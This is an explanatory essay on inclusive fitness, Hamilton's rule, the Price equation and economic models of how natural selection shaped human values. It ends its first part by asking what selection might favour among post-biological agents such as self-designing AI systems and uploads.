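# Inclusive fitness as the source of human values, and what selection would favour after biology

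## Natural selection, relatedness and inclusive fitness

In evolutionary biology, inclusive fitness is an individual's contribution to its own reproduction plus its contribution to the reproduction of others, with more distant relatives counting for less. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced the concept in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964) to explain why animals sometimes help others to their own disadvantage. It is now a basic concept in the study of social behaviour.

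Natural selection shaped the human mind too, but hardly anyone wants inclusive fitness. People want love, food, friends, respect and fair treatment. Many want children, though few want as many as they could have. A person's values, as the term is used here, are the things the person wants for their own sake. The company of friends is a value for someone who would want it even if it led to nothing else, unlike a car wanted only for getting to work.

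### The conditions for selection

The American geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differential reproduction: these differences go with different rates of survival and reproduction in a given environment.
3. Inheritance: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

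While all three hold, the population changes, because the variants that leave more descendants make up a growing share of it.

Lewontin pointed out that the population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents through chromosomes, other parts of the cell or culture, so the conditions do not require genes. They also do not require competition for scarce food. Suppose two strains of bacteria start in equal numbers in more broth than they can use, and one divides every 20 minutes while the other divides every 30. After two hours, the faster strain makes up 80% of the total without having taken any food from the slower one.

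Even bare molecules can meet the conditions for natural selection. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA in a solution with the enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutants, and some of these outgrew the original. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows RNA synthesis. With the chemical present, it doubled every 2.0 minutes, against 4.1 for the original type, but without the chemical both doubled every 1.0 minutes. A variant's fitness therefore depends on its environment, and its advantage can vanish when the environment changes.

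### Why a gene for helping relatives can spread

Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it lowers the reproduction of the animal that performs it and raises the reproduction of another. As Rubin (2024) stresses in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*, the word implies nothing about morality or intention. A honeybee worker, for example, gathers pollen to feed her mother's larvae and has no offspring herself. Since altruists leave fewer offspring, it seems at first that selection should remove altruism, so its persistence needs an explanation.

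In *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, a three-page letter published before his full model, Hamilton (1963) compares two versions of a gene: G, which inclines its carriers to help, and g, which has no effect. He argues that G spreads if helping adds to the next generation a set of genes in which G is more common than in the population as a whole, whether or not the helper benefits.

Helping a random stranger fails this test. If one animal in a hundred carries G, the stranger has a one in a hundred chance of carrying it, and its extra offspring carry G no more often than anyone else's, so nothing makes up for the offspring the helper gave up. By contrast, for any gene the helper carries, a full sister has a one in two chance of having inherited a copy from the same parent, which makes her about fifty times more likely than the stranger to carry G. If she has enough extra offspring to make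 up for those the helper gave up, G becomes more common, even though each act of helping leaves the helper with fewer offspring of its own.

On this view, parental care is one case of helping relatives who are likely to share one's genes. An animal's child has a one in two chance of carrying any given gene of that animal, and so does its full sibling, so offspring are special only because parents are usually well placed to help them.

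Hamilton's rule puts the test in symbols. Let *c* be the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring, and let *r* be their relatedness. Selection favours the helping trait when

*rb* > *c*

For a full sibling, *r* is 1/2. If helping means the helper has one fewer offspring and the sibling raises three more, *rb* is 1.5, which exceeds the one offspring lost, so a gene for giving that help spreads. The same help to a half-sibling (*r* = 1/4) gives an *rb* of only 0.75, so the gene declines. For the gene to spread, a half-sibling would have to gain more than four offspring for each one the helper loses, and a first cousin (*r* = 1/8) more than eight. Hamilton remarked that an animal in his model would give up its life to save more than two brothers but not to save one. He limited the remark to imaginary organisms whose genes alone determine their behaviour.

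The rule also limits both generosity and selfishness. Behaviour that benefits all neighbours alike, such as a bird's alarm call, should arise only where the risk is slight and neighbours are, on average, not too distantly related. Siblings in the model take from one another if the taker can use at least half of what the other loses. The theory therefore predicts that close kin will sometimes show restraint but will also compete a good deal.

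### What relatedness measures

Relatedness, *r*, is a comparison with the rest of the population. It is the chance that the partner of a gene's carrier is also a carrier, minus the chance that a non-carrier's partner is one. Rubin notes that a lot of confusion comes from misreading *r* as the share of genes that two individuals have in common, or as the chance that both carry a particular gene.

Full siblings show how the subtraction works. In a simplified species with only one copy of each gene, where a fraction *p* of the population carries G, a carrier's sibling has a 1/2 + *p*/2 chance of carrying it too. Half the time both siblings inherited the gene from the same parent, and otherwise the sibling's gene is effectively a random draw from the population. A non-carrier's sibling has a *p*/2 chance of carrying G, so the difference is 1/2 for any *p*. When 90% of the population carries G,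 the two chances are 0.95 and 0.45. For two strangers in that population, both chances are 0.9, so their relatedness is zero even though nearly everyone carries the gene. Help that goes to everyone equally doesn't make a gene more common relative to its rivals, however common it already is.

### What inclusive fitness counts

Hamilton defined an individual's inclusive fitness as the number of adult offspring it produces, minus the effects of help and harm from others, plus the weighted effects of its own help and harm on others' reproduction. Each effect on another individual is weighted by the relatedness between the two, which is 1 for clones, 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings, 1/8 for cousins, and so on down to zero.

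Suppose a woman raises four children, one of whom survives only because her brother fed the family through a bad year. She also saves the lives of two of her sister's five children. Her inclusive fitness excludes the child who survived because of her brother's help, which leaves three, and counts the two she saved as half each, which brings the total to four.

A popular version of the definition gives a different answer because it adds up an individual's own offspring and *all* the offspring of its relatives, weighted by relatedness. For this woman, that is 4 plus half of 5, or 6.5, before counting her brother's children. This sum is wrong because it credits her with three nieces and nephews she did nothing to help, and because it counts the same births again when her sister's fitness is calculated. Rubin shows the error with two altruistic relatives who help each other. The weighted sum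 for one of them is (*b* − *c*) + *r*(*b* − *c*), where the correct figure is *rb* − *c*. With *b* = 1.5, *c* = 1 and *r* = 1/2, the popular formula gives +0.75 and the correct one −0.25, so the popular formula can give a positive value for a trait that should decline under Hamilton's rule. Biologists sometimes use the weighted sum as a rough guide. In some models it identifies the right equilibrium, but it can be badly wrong about how likely a population is to reach one outcome rather than another.

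Inclusive fitness, correctly defined, measures the effects an individual causes. Strictly, it is also a statistic, because Hamilton's mathematics dealt with averages over all carriers of a given genotype. He described it for a single individual to make the idea vivid. He proved that average inclusive fitness rises in his model when individuals confer benefits on their neighbours. He inferred that organisms should come to look as if they were trying to maximise inclusive fitness, but biologists and philosophers still dispute this. The proof assumes that the effects of different individuals simply add up, and his use of fixed coefficients of relatedness is a good approximation only when selection is slow.

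### The Price equation

Hamilton's rule covers one sort of trait. A more general account of selection comes from George Price, who had worked as a chemist on the Manhattan Project before he turned to evolutionary theory in London. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes his equation as

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

Here *z* is any measurable trait, *z̄* is its average in the population, and Δ*z̄* is the change in that average from parents to offspring. Fitness, *w*, is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average, so *w* averages 1. The first term on the right, the selection term, is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second, the transmission term, covers mutation, miscopying and everything else that makes offspring differ systematically from their parents.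 In this term, Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between a parent and its own offspring, and E is the average over all parents; multiplying by *w* gives more weight to parents with more offspring.

The equation follows from subtracting the parental average, E(*z*), from the offspring average, E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)), which gives E(*wz*) − E(*z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*). Since E(*w*) is 1, the first two terms equal the covariance of *w* and *z*.

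If half the members of a population carry a trait and have three offspring each, and the other half lack it and have one each, the average is two offspring per member.

| | Share of parents | Offspring each | Relative fitness *w* | Share of next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers (*z* = 1) | 0.50 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Non-carriers (*z* = 0) | 0.50 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The covariance is E(*wz*) − E(*w*)E(*z*) = 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. If every offspring has the same trait value as its parent, the transmission term is zero, and the trait's share rises by 0.25, from 0.50 to 0.75.

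If one in three of the carriers' offspring instead loses the trait, selection still contributes +0.25, but the transmission term becomes 0.5 × 1.5 × (−1/3) = −0.25. The two cancel, so the trait's share stays at 0.50 as long as these numbers stay the same. The population's composition does not change even though it has variation, heredity and differential fitness, which Lewontin called sufficient for evolution by natural selection in a 1985 passage quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*.

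Hamilton's rule follows from the selection term. Suppose each individual's number of offspring is a base figure, minus *c* if it helps, plus *b* if its partner helps. The covariance of that number with the individual's own helping is then −*c* times the variance of helping, plus *b* times the covariance between the two partners' helping. Dividing by the variance gives *rb* − *c*, where *r* is the covariance between partners divided by the variance. This *r* is relatedness again, now as a statistical association, and selection depends on that association whether or not kinship produced it.

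Some theorists think that the equation is empty. Matthijs van Veelen and his colleagues compared it to a footballer's advice that the way to win is to score more goals than the other side. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, accepts the word "tautology", which he believes he was the first to apply to it, but he means that the equation expresses total change in another, equivalent form, as much useful mathematics does. Gardner adds that a child learning football does need to know that goals decide the game. The equation cannot forecast anything by itself, because the 3 and the 1 in the table have to come from observation or from a model of how the animals live, and they may differ in the next generation. But it does supply a definition of selection general enough to apply where there are no genes.

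### Selection without genes

Researchers have already used the equation this way. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* applies it to songs. The "ancestors" are singers, the "descendants" are the people they influenced, and a singer's fitness depends on how much influence the singer had. A song can become more common because its singers have more followers, which is selection, or it can change because followers alter what they learn, which is transmission.

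*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) starts from the same two terms but considers AI systems that design their own successors. Mutations in DNA are mostly small and undirected, whereas a program that writes its successor could produce one that barely resembles it in a single step. The transmission term, which biologists can often treat as a minor complication, might therefore matter as much as selection or more. These systems are one example of post-biological agents, which do not reproduce through genes. Uploads, or working software copies of particular human brains, would be another example if they could be made.

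This raises two questions. The first is how selection for a single quantity, inclusive fitness, left people with so many values, hardly any of which are about inclusive fitness. The second is whether selection among agents that no longer reproduce through genes would favour some other quantity, or no single quantity.

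## Whether inclusive fitness is an objective at all

Both questions assume that inclusive fitness is an objective of some kind. An objective is a quantity that a process or an agent increases, which can mean at least three things.

The objective may be only a statistic. A town's average income, for example, can rise because poorer people move away, though nobody was trying to raise it. The objective may also be what a design serves. The way a heart's valves and chambers fit together makes sense if the heart is for pumping blood, though the heart has no goal in mind. Or it may be a goal held in a mind, as when someone takes a second job to pay for a house. According to *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, a paper on purpose in nature, biologists use the word "fitness" in the first two senses, both to describe how traits spread and to name a goal that accounts for the way an organism's parts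 work together.

Different claims about human values rely on different senses of "objective". Suppose a biologist says that genes for parental love spread because loved children survived more often. This is a claim about the statistic, and counts of surviving children could support it. If she adds that parental love is *for* raising inclusive fitness, and so expects it to weaken as relatedness falls, her claim relies on the design sense. If she says that parents love their children in order to spread their genes, she is describing a goal in their minds, and she is wrong about nearly all parents.

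Nate Soares, an AI researcher writing as So8res (2022), uses two hypothetical offers in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* to test whether people's goal is inclusive fitness. The first would replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food, and would make you attractive enough to offset any mates you lost as a result. The second would kill you and turn your atoms into a machine that does everything possible to spread your genes. A person whose goal was inclusive fitness would accept the first offer and consider the second among the best they could ever get. Hardly anyone would take either. Selection can favour a mind that wants other things, as long as wanting them raises fitness.

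That leaves the design sense. Most evolutionary explanations of particular values depend on it, and biologists have argued about it for decades.

### The case for a design objective

In *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Wild and West (2026) state that natural selection could lead organisms to maximise a quantity only if the organisms control it and selection favours genes that increase it.

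An individual does not fully control how many offspring it has, which counts against treating offspring number as its objective, even though genes whose carriers average more offspring do spread. A bird's offspring may include chicks that survived because her sister helped to feed them, and the bird does not control whether her sister helps. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, take this point about control from Stuart West and Andy Gardner. They compare offspring number to being in a group of four. An animal can have a tendency to join groups, but the size of the group depends on the others. Inclusive fitness leaves out the help the bird receives and counts the help she gives, so she can raise it by changing only her own behaviour.

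In one of Levin and Grafen's models, each group has one randomly chosen potential helper and one randomly chosen potential recipient. Helping always leaves the helper with fewer offspring of her own, but it changes her inclusive fitness by *rb* − *c*, which is positive exactly when the gene for helping spreads. Inclusive fitness is also easier to measure in the field than the average number of offspring over all carriers of the gene, which requires knowing which animals carry it. A biologist can estimate *b* and *c* by watching who helps whom and counting offspring, and can get *r* from a family tree.

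Alan Grafen has tried to turn this reasoning into theorems. His "formal Darwinism" project, described in *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, links the Price equation to optimisation programs, which are mathematical descriptions of an agent picking the best of its available options. Those links depend on explicit assumptions about genetics. The paper extends the Price equation to varying environments and fluctuating populations, but does not prove that organisms maximise anything.

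"Maximise" also has a narrow meaning in this work. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* endorses a test that compares a rare mutant with the type that makes up the rest of the population. A trait is at its maximum when no such mutant would do better. The standard therefore changes with the population, and animals at the maximum need not have more offspring than their ancestors.

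### The case against it

In 2010 the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita and the entomologist E. O. Wilson attacked inclusive fitness theory in *Nature*. Wilson had once been one of its main proponents. Woodford (2019) recounts in *Evaluating inclusive fitness* that one reply criticising their paper had 137 signatories. In *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution of Eusociality*, Nowak and Allen (2015) stood by the attack. They said the concept was of limited value for understanding social behaviour and called the mathematics of the rebuttals dubious. Critics of inclusive fitness prefer to model each case directly by tracking how common the genes become.

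Their main objection to treating inclusive fitness as a design objective is that it assigns each offspring to the individual whose behaviour caused it, which requires the effects of different individuals to be additive. Suppose one hunter can feed one extra child, while two hunters together can feed three. The third child depends on both hunters, so giving each full credit counts the child twice, and giving neither any credit leaves it out.

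Alarm calls raise a related difficulty. A bird that calls shows predators where it is, so it may gain less from other birds' calls than a silent bird does. The benefit of a call then depends on the genes of both the caller and the bird that hears it. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (Birch, 2017) quotes Allen and Nowak's conclusion that "there is no inclusive fitness at the level of the individual". Birch, a philosopher of biology, thinks the critics are right that these assumptions rarely hold exactly. He also quotes Grafen's admission that nobody has settled how to define inclusive fitness when effects are not additive.

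Birch replies that the problem nearly disappears when selection acts on small differences. Suppose every bird calls on 50% of occasions and a mutant calls on 51%. The mutant's effects on its own safety and its neighbours' safety are proportional to the difference, 0.01. The effect that causes the problem arises only when the mutant's extra calling combines with a related neighbour's, so it is proportional to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. A biologist can ignore it and still get the direction of selection right.

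Hamilton thought the differences were usually small, following the geneticist R. A. Fisher, who compared adaptation to focusing a microscope. A tiny random turn of the knob has nearly an even chance of improving the focus, but a large one will probably overshoot. The odds are worse for a mutation that changes many features of an organism at once. However, Motoo Kimura pointed out that mutations with small effects are more likely to die out by chance. H. Allen Orr then showed that the early steps towards an optimum tend to be larger than Fisher thought and the later ones smaller.

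The assumption of weak selection also depends on population size. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* accepts it for very large populations. But in bees and wasps with simple societies, the effective population can be as low as 100, and chance can wipe out mutations that are only slightly useful. So the approximation is least reliable for the small populations in which some insect societies may have begun.

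More recently, Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions challenged inclusive fitness and proposed replacing it with "folk inclusive fitness", which counts all of an individual's own offspring, including those it owes to help, plus its weighted effects on others. They consider pairs of animals in which one must help for the other to breed. The first animal chooses a role, the second must take the remaining one, and the breeder has two offspring. If inclusive fitness leaves out every offspring that depended on help, breeding scores 0 and helping scores 2*r*, so the first animal should choose to help, which is absurd. Wild and West answer that the definition removes only help that departs from the population average. A shift towards helping then subtracts 2 from the animal's inclusive fitness and adds 2*r*, which is a net loss unless the two are clones.

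Wild and West also find that the proposed replacement counts some births twice, as the popular weighted sum does. Between full siblings, it makes selection seem to favour altruism whenever *b* exceeds *c*, when *b* has to exceed 2*c*. Fromhage and Jennions try to correct for this by comparing what happens when the individual acts with what would have happened if it had not. Wild and West say that the two errors then cancel out and the answer matches that of inclusive fitness.

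A limited claim survives, and Birch states it best. When selection builds a complex trait through many small changes, inclusive fitness is the standard for whether each change is an improvement. For example, selection might first make a bird better at feeding itself, then make it feed its relatives more, then reduce how much that help lowers the bird's own reproduction. The bird's own reproduction falls during the middle stage, but each change that spreads raises its inclusive fitness.

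Organisms can fall far short of the standard that inclusive fitness sets. Progress towards it can stall because the environment changes, chance outweighs selection or genetic constraints prevent further improvement. Birch therefore treats the claim that organisms maximise inclusive fitness as a conjecture to test in each population. For human values, this makes it reasonable to ask how a capacity such as parental attachment raised inclusive fitness as it evolved under selection, but gives no reason to assume that anything people now want is the best way to raise it.

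### Unity of purpose

Saying what an organism is designed for also assumes that all its parts are designed for the same thing. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that we can treat a biological entity as an agent only if its adaptations appear to serve a single purpose. Jonathan Birch's review of the book uses the Brazilian ant *Forelius pusillus* to show why describing organisms as agents is appealing. Each evening some workers seal the nest from the outside and die in the cold, which makes their sisters more likely to survive. It is natural to say that the workers act to protect the nest.

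Most groups of animals do not meet Okasha's condition, because their members compete with one another. A human body is also a group, but its cells compete little enough to work together. Okasha sees natural selection itself as a process with no goals, and it reliably maximises a quantity only under restrictive assumptions. Birch doubts that unity of purpose is enough to make something an agent. The parts of a watch also serve one purpose, but nobody thinks of a watch as choosing. He thinks people describe organisms as choosing because organisms also behave flexibly.

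When genes conflict, an animal's traits no longer all serve one goal. An animal usually has two copies of each gene and passes each copy to about half its offspring. Some genes get into more than half, which biologists call meiotic drive. Suppose one such gene gets into 90% of its carrier's offspring but harms fertility, so the carrier has eight offspring instead of ten. The gene reaches 7.2 offspring on average, compared with five for an ordinary copy in a healthy animal. It therefore spreads while it is rare, even though its carriers have fewer young. The carrier's body has one trait that serves the spread of a single gene and many others that serve reproduction.

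Most of the carrier's other genes do worse as a result, since each reaches four offspring instead of five. Selection therefore tends to favour mutations elsewhere in the genome that silence the driving gene. Biologists call this the "parliament of the genes", and Levin and Grafen cite it to explain why treating the whole organism as the unit of design has worked so well. Selection usually produces organisms unified enough to be treated this way, but it can fail to.

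Birch describes a subtler conflict, which the economist Arthur Robson first set out. Animals of type A have either 1 or 9 offspring, with equal chances, and animals of type B have either 1 or 8. Any individual that could choose would pick A. But suppose the weather determines the outcome for all the As at once, while each B's outcome is independent. The Bs average 4.5 offspring every year. Over one good year and one bad year, the As multiply by 9 × 1 = 9 and the Bs by 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25. The gene for choosing B outcompetes the gene for choosing A, although it lowers each carrier's expected number of offspring from 5 to 4.5.

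Okasha sees this as a case where evolution and rational choice diverge, and Birch also sees a conflict of interest between gene and organism. Robson and Larry Samuelson have speculated that it shaped human fears. People worry more about air accidents than about driving, perhaps because dangers beyond one's control tended to strike everyone at once. This is still a conjecture, and Birch calls for experiments on it.

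### When average fitness stops rising

Inclusive fitness could still be an objective in the statistical sense if selection at least pushed average fitness up. Fisher published his fundamental theorem of natural selection to this effect in 1930. It follows from the Price equation, Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*), if the trait *z* is fitness itself.

Let *f* be the number of offspring of an individual and *f̄* the population average, so that relative fitness *w* is *f*/*f̄*. Putting *f* in place of *z* gives

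Δ*f̄* = Cov(*f*/*f̄*, *f*) + E(*w*Δ*f*)

The covariance of *f* with itself is its variance, so

Δ*f̄* = Var(*f*)/*f̄* + E(*w*Δ*f*)

If every offspring has exactly the fitness of its parent, the last term is zero. A variance cannot be negative, so average fitness rises until every individual has the same fitness. In the earlier example, where half the members have three offspring and half have one, the variance is 1, so average fitness rises by 1/2, from 2 to 2.5.

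Mutation can undo this. If a third of the carriers' offspring lose the trait and so have two fewer offspring each, the last term is 0.5 × 1.5 × (−2/3) = −0.5, and average fitness stays at 2. If half of them lose it, the term is −0.75 and average fitness falls to 1.75, even though the effect of selection is unchanged.

Average fitness can fall without any mutation if an individual's fitness depends on what others do. In an example from Rubin, each altruist gives up 1 unit of fitness to give its partner 2, so everyone gains 1 if all are altruists and 0 if none are. If partners meet at random, non-altruists always do better than the altruists around them, so selection lowers the average gain from 1 to 0.

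Even where the theorem holds, average fitness can rise only to the level of the fittest type already present. Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, contrasts this with economists' models of choice. An ideal chooser compares all the available actions and takes the best. Selection improves existing traits in small steps, so it can stop at a local optimum even when there is a better one nearby.

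Mutation can also make a population leave the higher hill for the lower one. Harris reviews a model of this, called "survival of the flattest", before turning to machines. Genotypes lie along a line, and fitness forms a bell-shaped hill with peak *f*<sub>max</sub> and width *s*. Mutation shifts each offspring a random distance left or right of its parent, with typical size *σ*. Let *ν* = *σ*²/*s*², which is large when the hill is narrow compared with the size of the mutations. Once the population has settled into a steady spread around the peak, it multiplies in each generation by

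*λ* = *f*<sub>max</sub> × √(2 / (2 + *ν* + √(*ν*² + 4*ν*)))

For a narrow hill with a peak of 1.5 and *ν* = 1, the inner root is √5 ≈ 2.236. The fraction is then 2/5.236 ≈ 0.382, and its square root is 0.618. Multiplying by 1.5 gives about 0.93. The table compares this with a broad hill whose peak is 1.2, with each population starting at size 1.

| Hill | Peak fitness | *ν* | Square-root factor | Growth per generation | Size after ten generations |
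|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1.5 | 1 | 0.618 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Broad | 1.2 | 0.01 | 0.951 | 1.14 | 3.76 |

The fittest individuals are at the top of the narrow hill, but mutations move most of their descendants down its sides, and that population shrinks. On the broad hill, mutants are nearly as fit as their parents, and the population grows. Harris reports that experiments with viruses have confirmed this prediction.

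Selection in this model favours the type whose descendants multiply fastest in the long run, which may not be the type with the most offspring now. This long-run growth depends on what the descendants mutate into as well as on what the individual does, even if one calls it "fitness" and says that selection increases it. This matters more in Harris's own model of self-designing AI, where a descendant may be nothing like its parent.

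### Copies of what?

Better mathematics would also leave open whether inclusive fitness has to involve genomes at all, a question TurnTrout raised in a comment on So8res's essay. Past selection is equally compatible with the descriptions "organisms came to spread copies of their genes" and "organisms came to spread copies of whatever pattern makes them up", whether that pattern is stored in DNA or in computer memory. A squirrel can make more animals like itself only through its genes, so both descriptions fit the whole history of squirrels.

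Counting genes and counting copies of a mind would give different results for uploads. Suppose a woman with no children has her brain copied into software that runs in a million copies. She has left nothing behind if we count her genes, but she has had more success than anyone in history if we count copies of the pattern that makes up her mind. Conversely, a laboratory could fill a million vials with her DNA without producing anyone who resembles her.

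None of the three senses of "objective" decides between the two counts. As a statistic, fitness can follow either one, since the Price equation works for whatever a researcher chooses to track. Design does not settle the matter, because both descriptions fit every step by which selection built the human mind. The process also has no intention behind it. So8res agrees that "evolution is not really the sort of entity that can want" one outcome over another.

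So8res appeals to what people want by asking parents whether they would protest if their children were going to move from flesh to silicon, on the grounds that this destroyed almost everything of value in them. He expects most parents would go on loving their children. Whatever parents felt, selection among the uploaded children would act on differences in how often their software was copied. Their old genomes would affect the outcome only through traces left in that software.

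## Why selection built many desires instead of one

Selection can favour a mind that wants many things, but it is less obvious why it would favour that mind over one that wants only descendants. Someone who wanted only descendants would still eat, keep warm and look for a partner, because she would know that she needed to do these things to have children. Hunger seems redundant in such a person, and it carries a risk, since people who like food for its own sake may eat until it harms them.

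Economists met this puzzle when they asked where preferences come from. They describe what a person wants with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person wants more. People readily have fewer children in exchange for other goods, and Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why human utility functions contain anything besides offspring.

Their answer treats evolution as a principal-agent problem. In the ordinary version, a shop owner (the principal) wants high profits and hires a manager (the agent) who knows the customers better. The owner cannot make every decision herself, so she designs the manager's pay to encourage profitable ones. In the evolutionary version, natural selection is the principal and an individual organism is the agent, and selection sets the organism's desires instead of its pay.

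The idea that selection chooses a utility function is a metaphor for trial and error. Individuals inherit slightly different utility functions, and the ones that lead to the most descendants become common. The metaphor also assumes that this process has gone on long enough to find the best function available. If it has, the puzzle is why that function would include proxy values, which are things people want for their own sake because wanting them used to raise fitness.

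### Too few children to learn from

One answer is that a single life contains too little evidence about what leads to descendants. *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson 2001) describes a model in which an individual repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs, such as two valleys in which to look for food. The amount of food varies from visit to visit, and the amount eaten determines how fast offspring arrive. Robson finds that an individual with an inborn utility function for food needs only a simple rule of thumb to maximise its expected number of offspring.

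An individual that cared only about offspring could instead judge each valley by the children it had while feeding there. It would have too few children to compare the valleys reliably, so it would sometimes settle on the worse one.

A standard calculation from statistics shows how serious this problem is. Suppose a food raises the mean number of surviving offspring from 2.0 to 2.1, and the variance is 2 with or without the food. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a test with a 5% rate of false alarms, a researcher would need this many lives in each group:

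2 × variance × (1.96 + 0.84)² / difference² = 2 × 2 × 7.84 / 0.01 ≈ 3,100

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level (two-sided) and the 0.84 from the 80% power. An individual has one life, so it cannot learn from its own offspring that the food helps.

A forager can learn much faster which valley yields more food. If one valley yields 10% more than the other on average, and daily yields have a standard deviation of 30% of the mean, the same formula gives about 140 days in each valley, so the forager could collect enough evidence within a year.

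Selection works on the offspring of the whole population. In a simplified species with one copy of each gene, suppose carriers of a gene for liking the food average 2.1 surviving offspring and everyone else averages 2.0. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by 5% per generation. In a population large enough for chance to matter little, the gene goes from 1% to 99% in about 190 generations, and no individual has to learn that the food helps. Robson describes the utility function as substituting the experience of many individuals for that of one.

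He compares this with the chess program Deep Blue, which could look only a limited number of moves ahead and then had to score the resulting position. The scores could come from analysing many complete games to measure how much each piece adds to the chance of winning. Similarly, a taste for food scores a situation whose effect on the number of descendants is too far ahead to calculate.

Building in desires takes less information than building in the right action for every choice, which selection could also have done. With 100 foods, an animal without desires would need an instruction for each of the 4,950 possible pairs, while a utility function needs only 100 values and a way of comparing them.

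Robson's argument depends on food having the same effect on offspring for many generations. If the effect changes, the taste for food will be out of date until selection alters it. In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen (2003) objects more broadly to Robson's accounts of how utility functions and flexible choice evolved. He argues that Robson ignores distinctions made in other evolutionary work, and that taking them seriously gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

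### Misjudging what an act leads to

Desires can also make up for errors of judgement. In *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006), an individual makes one decision, such as whether to eat food that is risky to get. It survives long enough to reproduce with probability *p* if it eats and *q* if it does not. The individual gets a noisy clue about each probability and has to use the same rule to turn both clues into estimates, even if one clue is much more reliable than the other.

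Success gives the individual a utility of 1, and eating gives it *y*. It eats if *y* plus its estimate of *p* − *q*, the amount by which eating raises its chance of success, is above zero. If *y* is zero, it eats only as a means to success. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that zero is best if eating makes no difference on average in the cases where the individual thinks it makes none. If eating actually helps or harms on average in those cases, a corresponding liking or dislike for it will raise the individual's chance of success.

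In one example, the individual sees *p* exactly, and *p* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. *q* is always 1/3, but the individual doesn't know this, and its clue about *q* is a random number between 0 and 1. If it wants only success, it eats whenever *p* is higher than the random number, and it succeeds 50% of the time. The best taste for eating is *y* = 1/3, which makes it eat more often and succeed 52.5% of the time. An individual that knew *q* would eat whenever *p* was above 1/3 and would succeed 55.6% of the time without any taste for eating.

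The best strength for the taste, *y*, depends on how informative the individual's judgement is. Suppose the true gain from eating averages 0.1 plus *b* times the estimated gain, so a small *b* means that the estimate is a poor guide to the true gain. The best *y* is then 0.1/*b*. If *b* is 0.5, *y* is 0.2, and a low enough estimate can still stop the individual from eating. If *b* is 0.05, *y* is 2, which is twice the utility of success itself, and no estimate can outweigh it. Samuelson and Swinkels see something like this in the urge to cough when a sip of water goes down the wrong way at a dinner party. People rarely have good enough information to justify holding the cough in, and the urge is hard to resist.

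The model also offers an explanation of temptation. A hunter may judge the danger of a hunt well, because he can observe the weather and the movements of the herds. His belief that he can safely skip a meal is less reliable, since famine can follow many years of plenty. A strong liking for steak would keep him from skipping meals he needs, but it would also send him on hunts he should avoid. Selection can do better with a moderate liking for steak plus discomfort at leaving an available steak uneaten. The discomfort affects his choice at the table without affecting his decision to hunt. It also explains why someone might put the cashews away before dinner, even though, on a simpler view of preferences, an option she turns down cannot make her worse off.

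All this rests on the assumption that selection cannot just correct the individual's beliefs. Samuelson and Swinkels defend it with the example of vitamin A. Small mutations can make people like carrots a little more or a little less, and selection can keep whichever level of liking works best. Innate knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would require a trial-and-error search through vastly more possibilities. Larger brains also use a lot of energy and make childbirth more dangerous.

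### Combining ancestral and local evidence

Rayo and Robson divide the relevant evidence into two kinds. Some facts, such as the value of fatty food, stay the same for many generations, so selection can adapt desires to them. Others, such as where the food is today, are local, and only the individual can observe them. The best choice takes account of both.

An individual who knew all these facts could want offspring alone and still choose perfectly. But nobody is born knowing, for example, that the match between two parents' immune systems affects their children's health. Instead, people with compatible immune systems seem to smell good to each other. Selection could also have produced an automaton with a fixed response to every local situation, but the list of responses would be immense. Rayo and Robson think humans are closer to a third design, in which ancestral evidence shapes desires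 and the individual uses local evidence to pursue them.

They prove that this design can lead to the same choices as full knowledge would. The utility function that achieves this is the number of offspring plus a term for the individual's own actions, such as how much it eats. A utility function that counted only offspring would almost never be enough. The proof assumes that each action has diminishing returns, that better conditions raise the return to every action, and that doing more of one action never lowers the return to another.

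Suppose fitness falls with the square of the distance between the amount of fat a person eats and the best amount. Ancestral evidence points to 100 grams a day, while the person's own experience points to 60. Let *w* be the share of the total precision that comes from the ancestral evidence, so *w* is 0.5 if the two sources are equally reliable. The best choice is 100*w* + 60(1 − *w*). She will choose this amount if her utility is fitness minus *w*/(1 − *w*) times the square of her distance from 100 grams. The factor *w*/(1 − *w*) measures the strength of the inborn desire.

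| *w* | Strength of the desire | Amount eaten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 64 g |
| 0.5 | 1 | 80 g |
| 0.9 | 9 | 96 g |

Eating 10 grams too little reduces fitness by the same amount in every row, but the desire is 81 times as strong in the last row as in the first. Its strength depends on how much the ancestral evidence adds to what the person can find out alone. People can therefore lack a strong inborn desire for something that matters enormously for fitness, as long as they can judge its effects for themselves.

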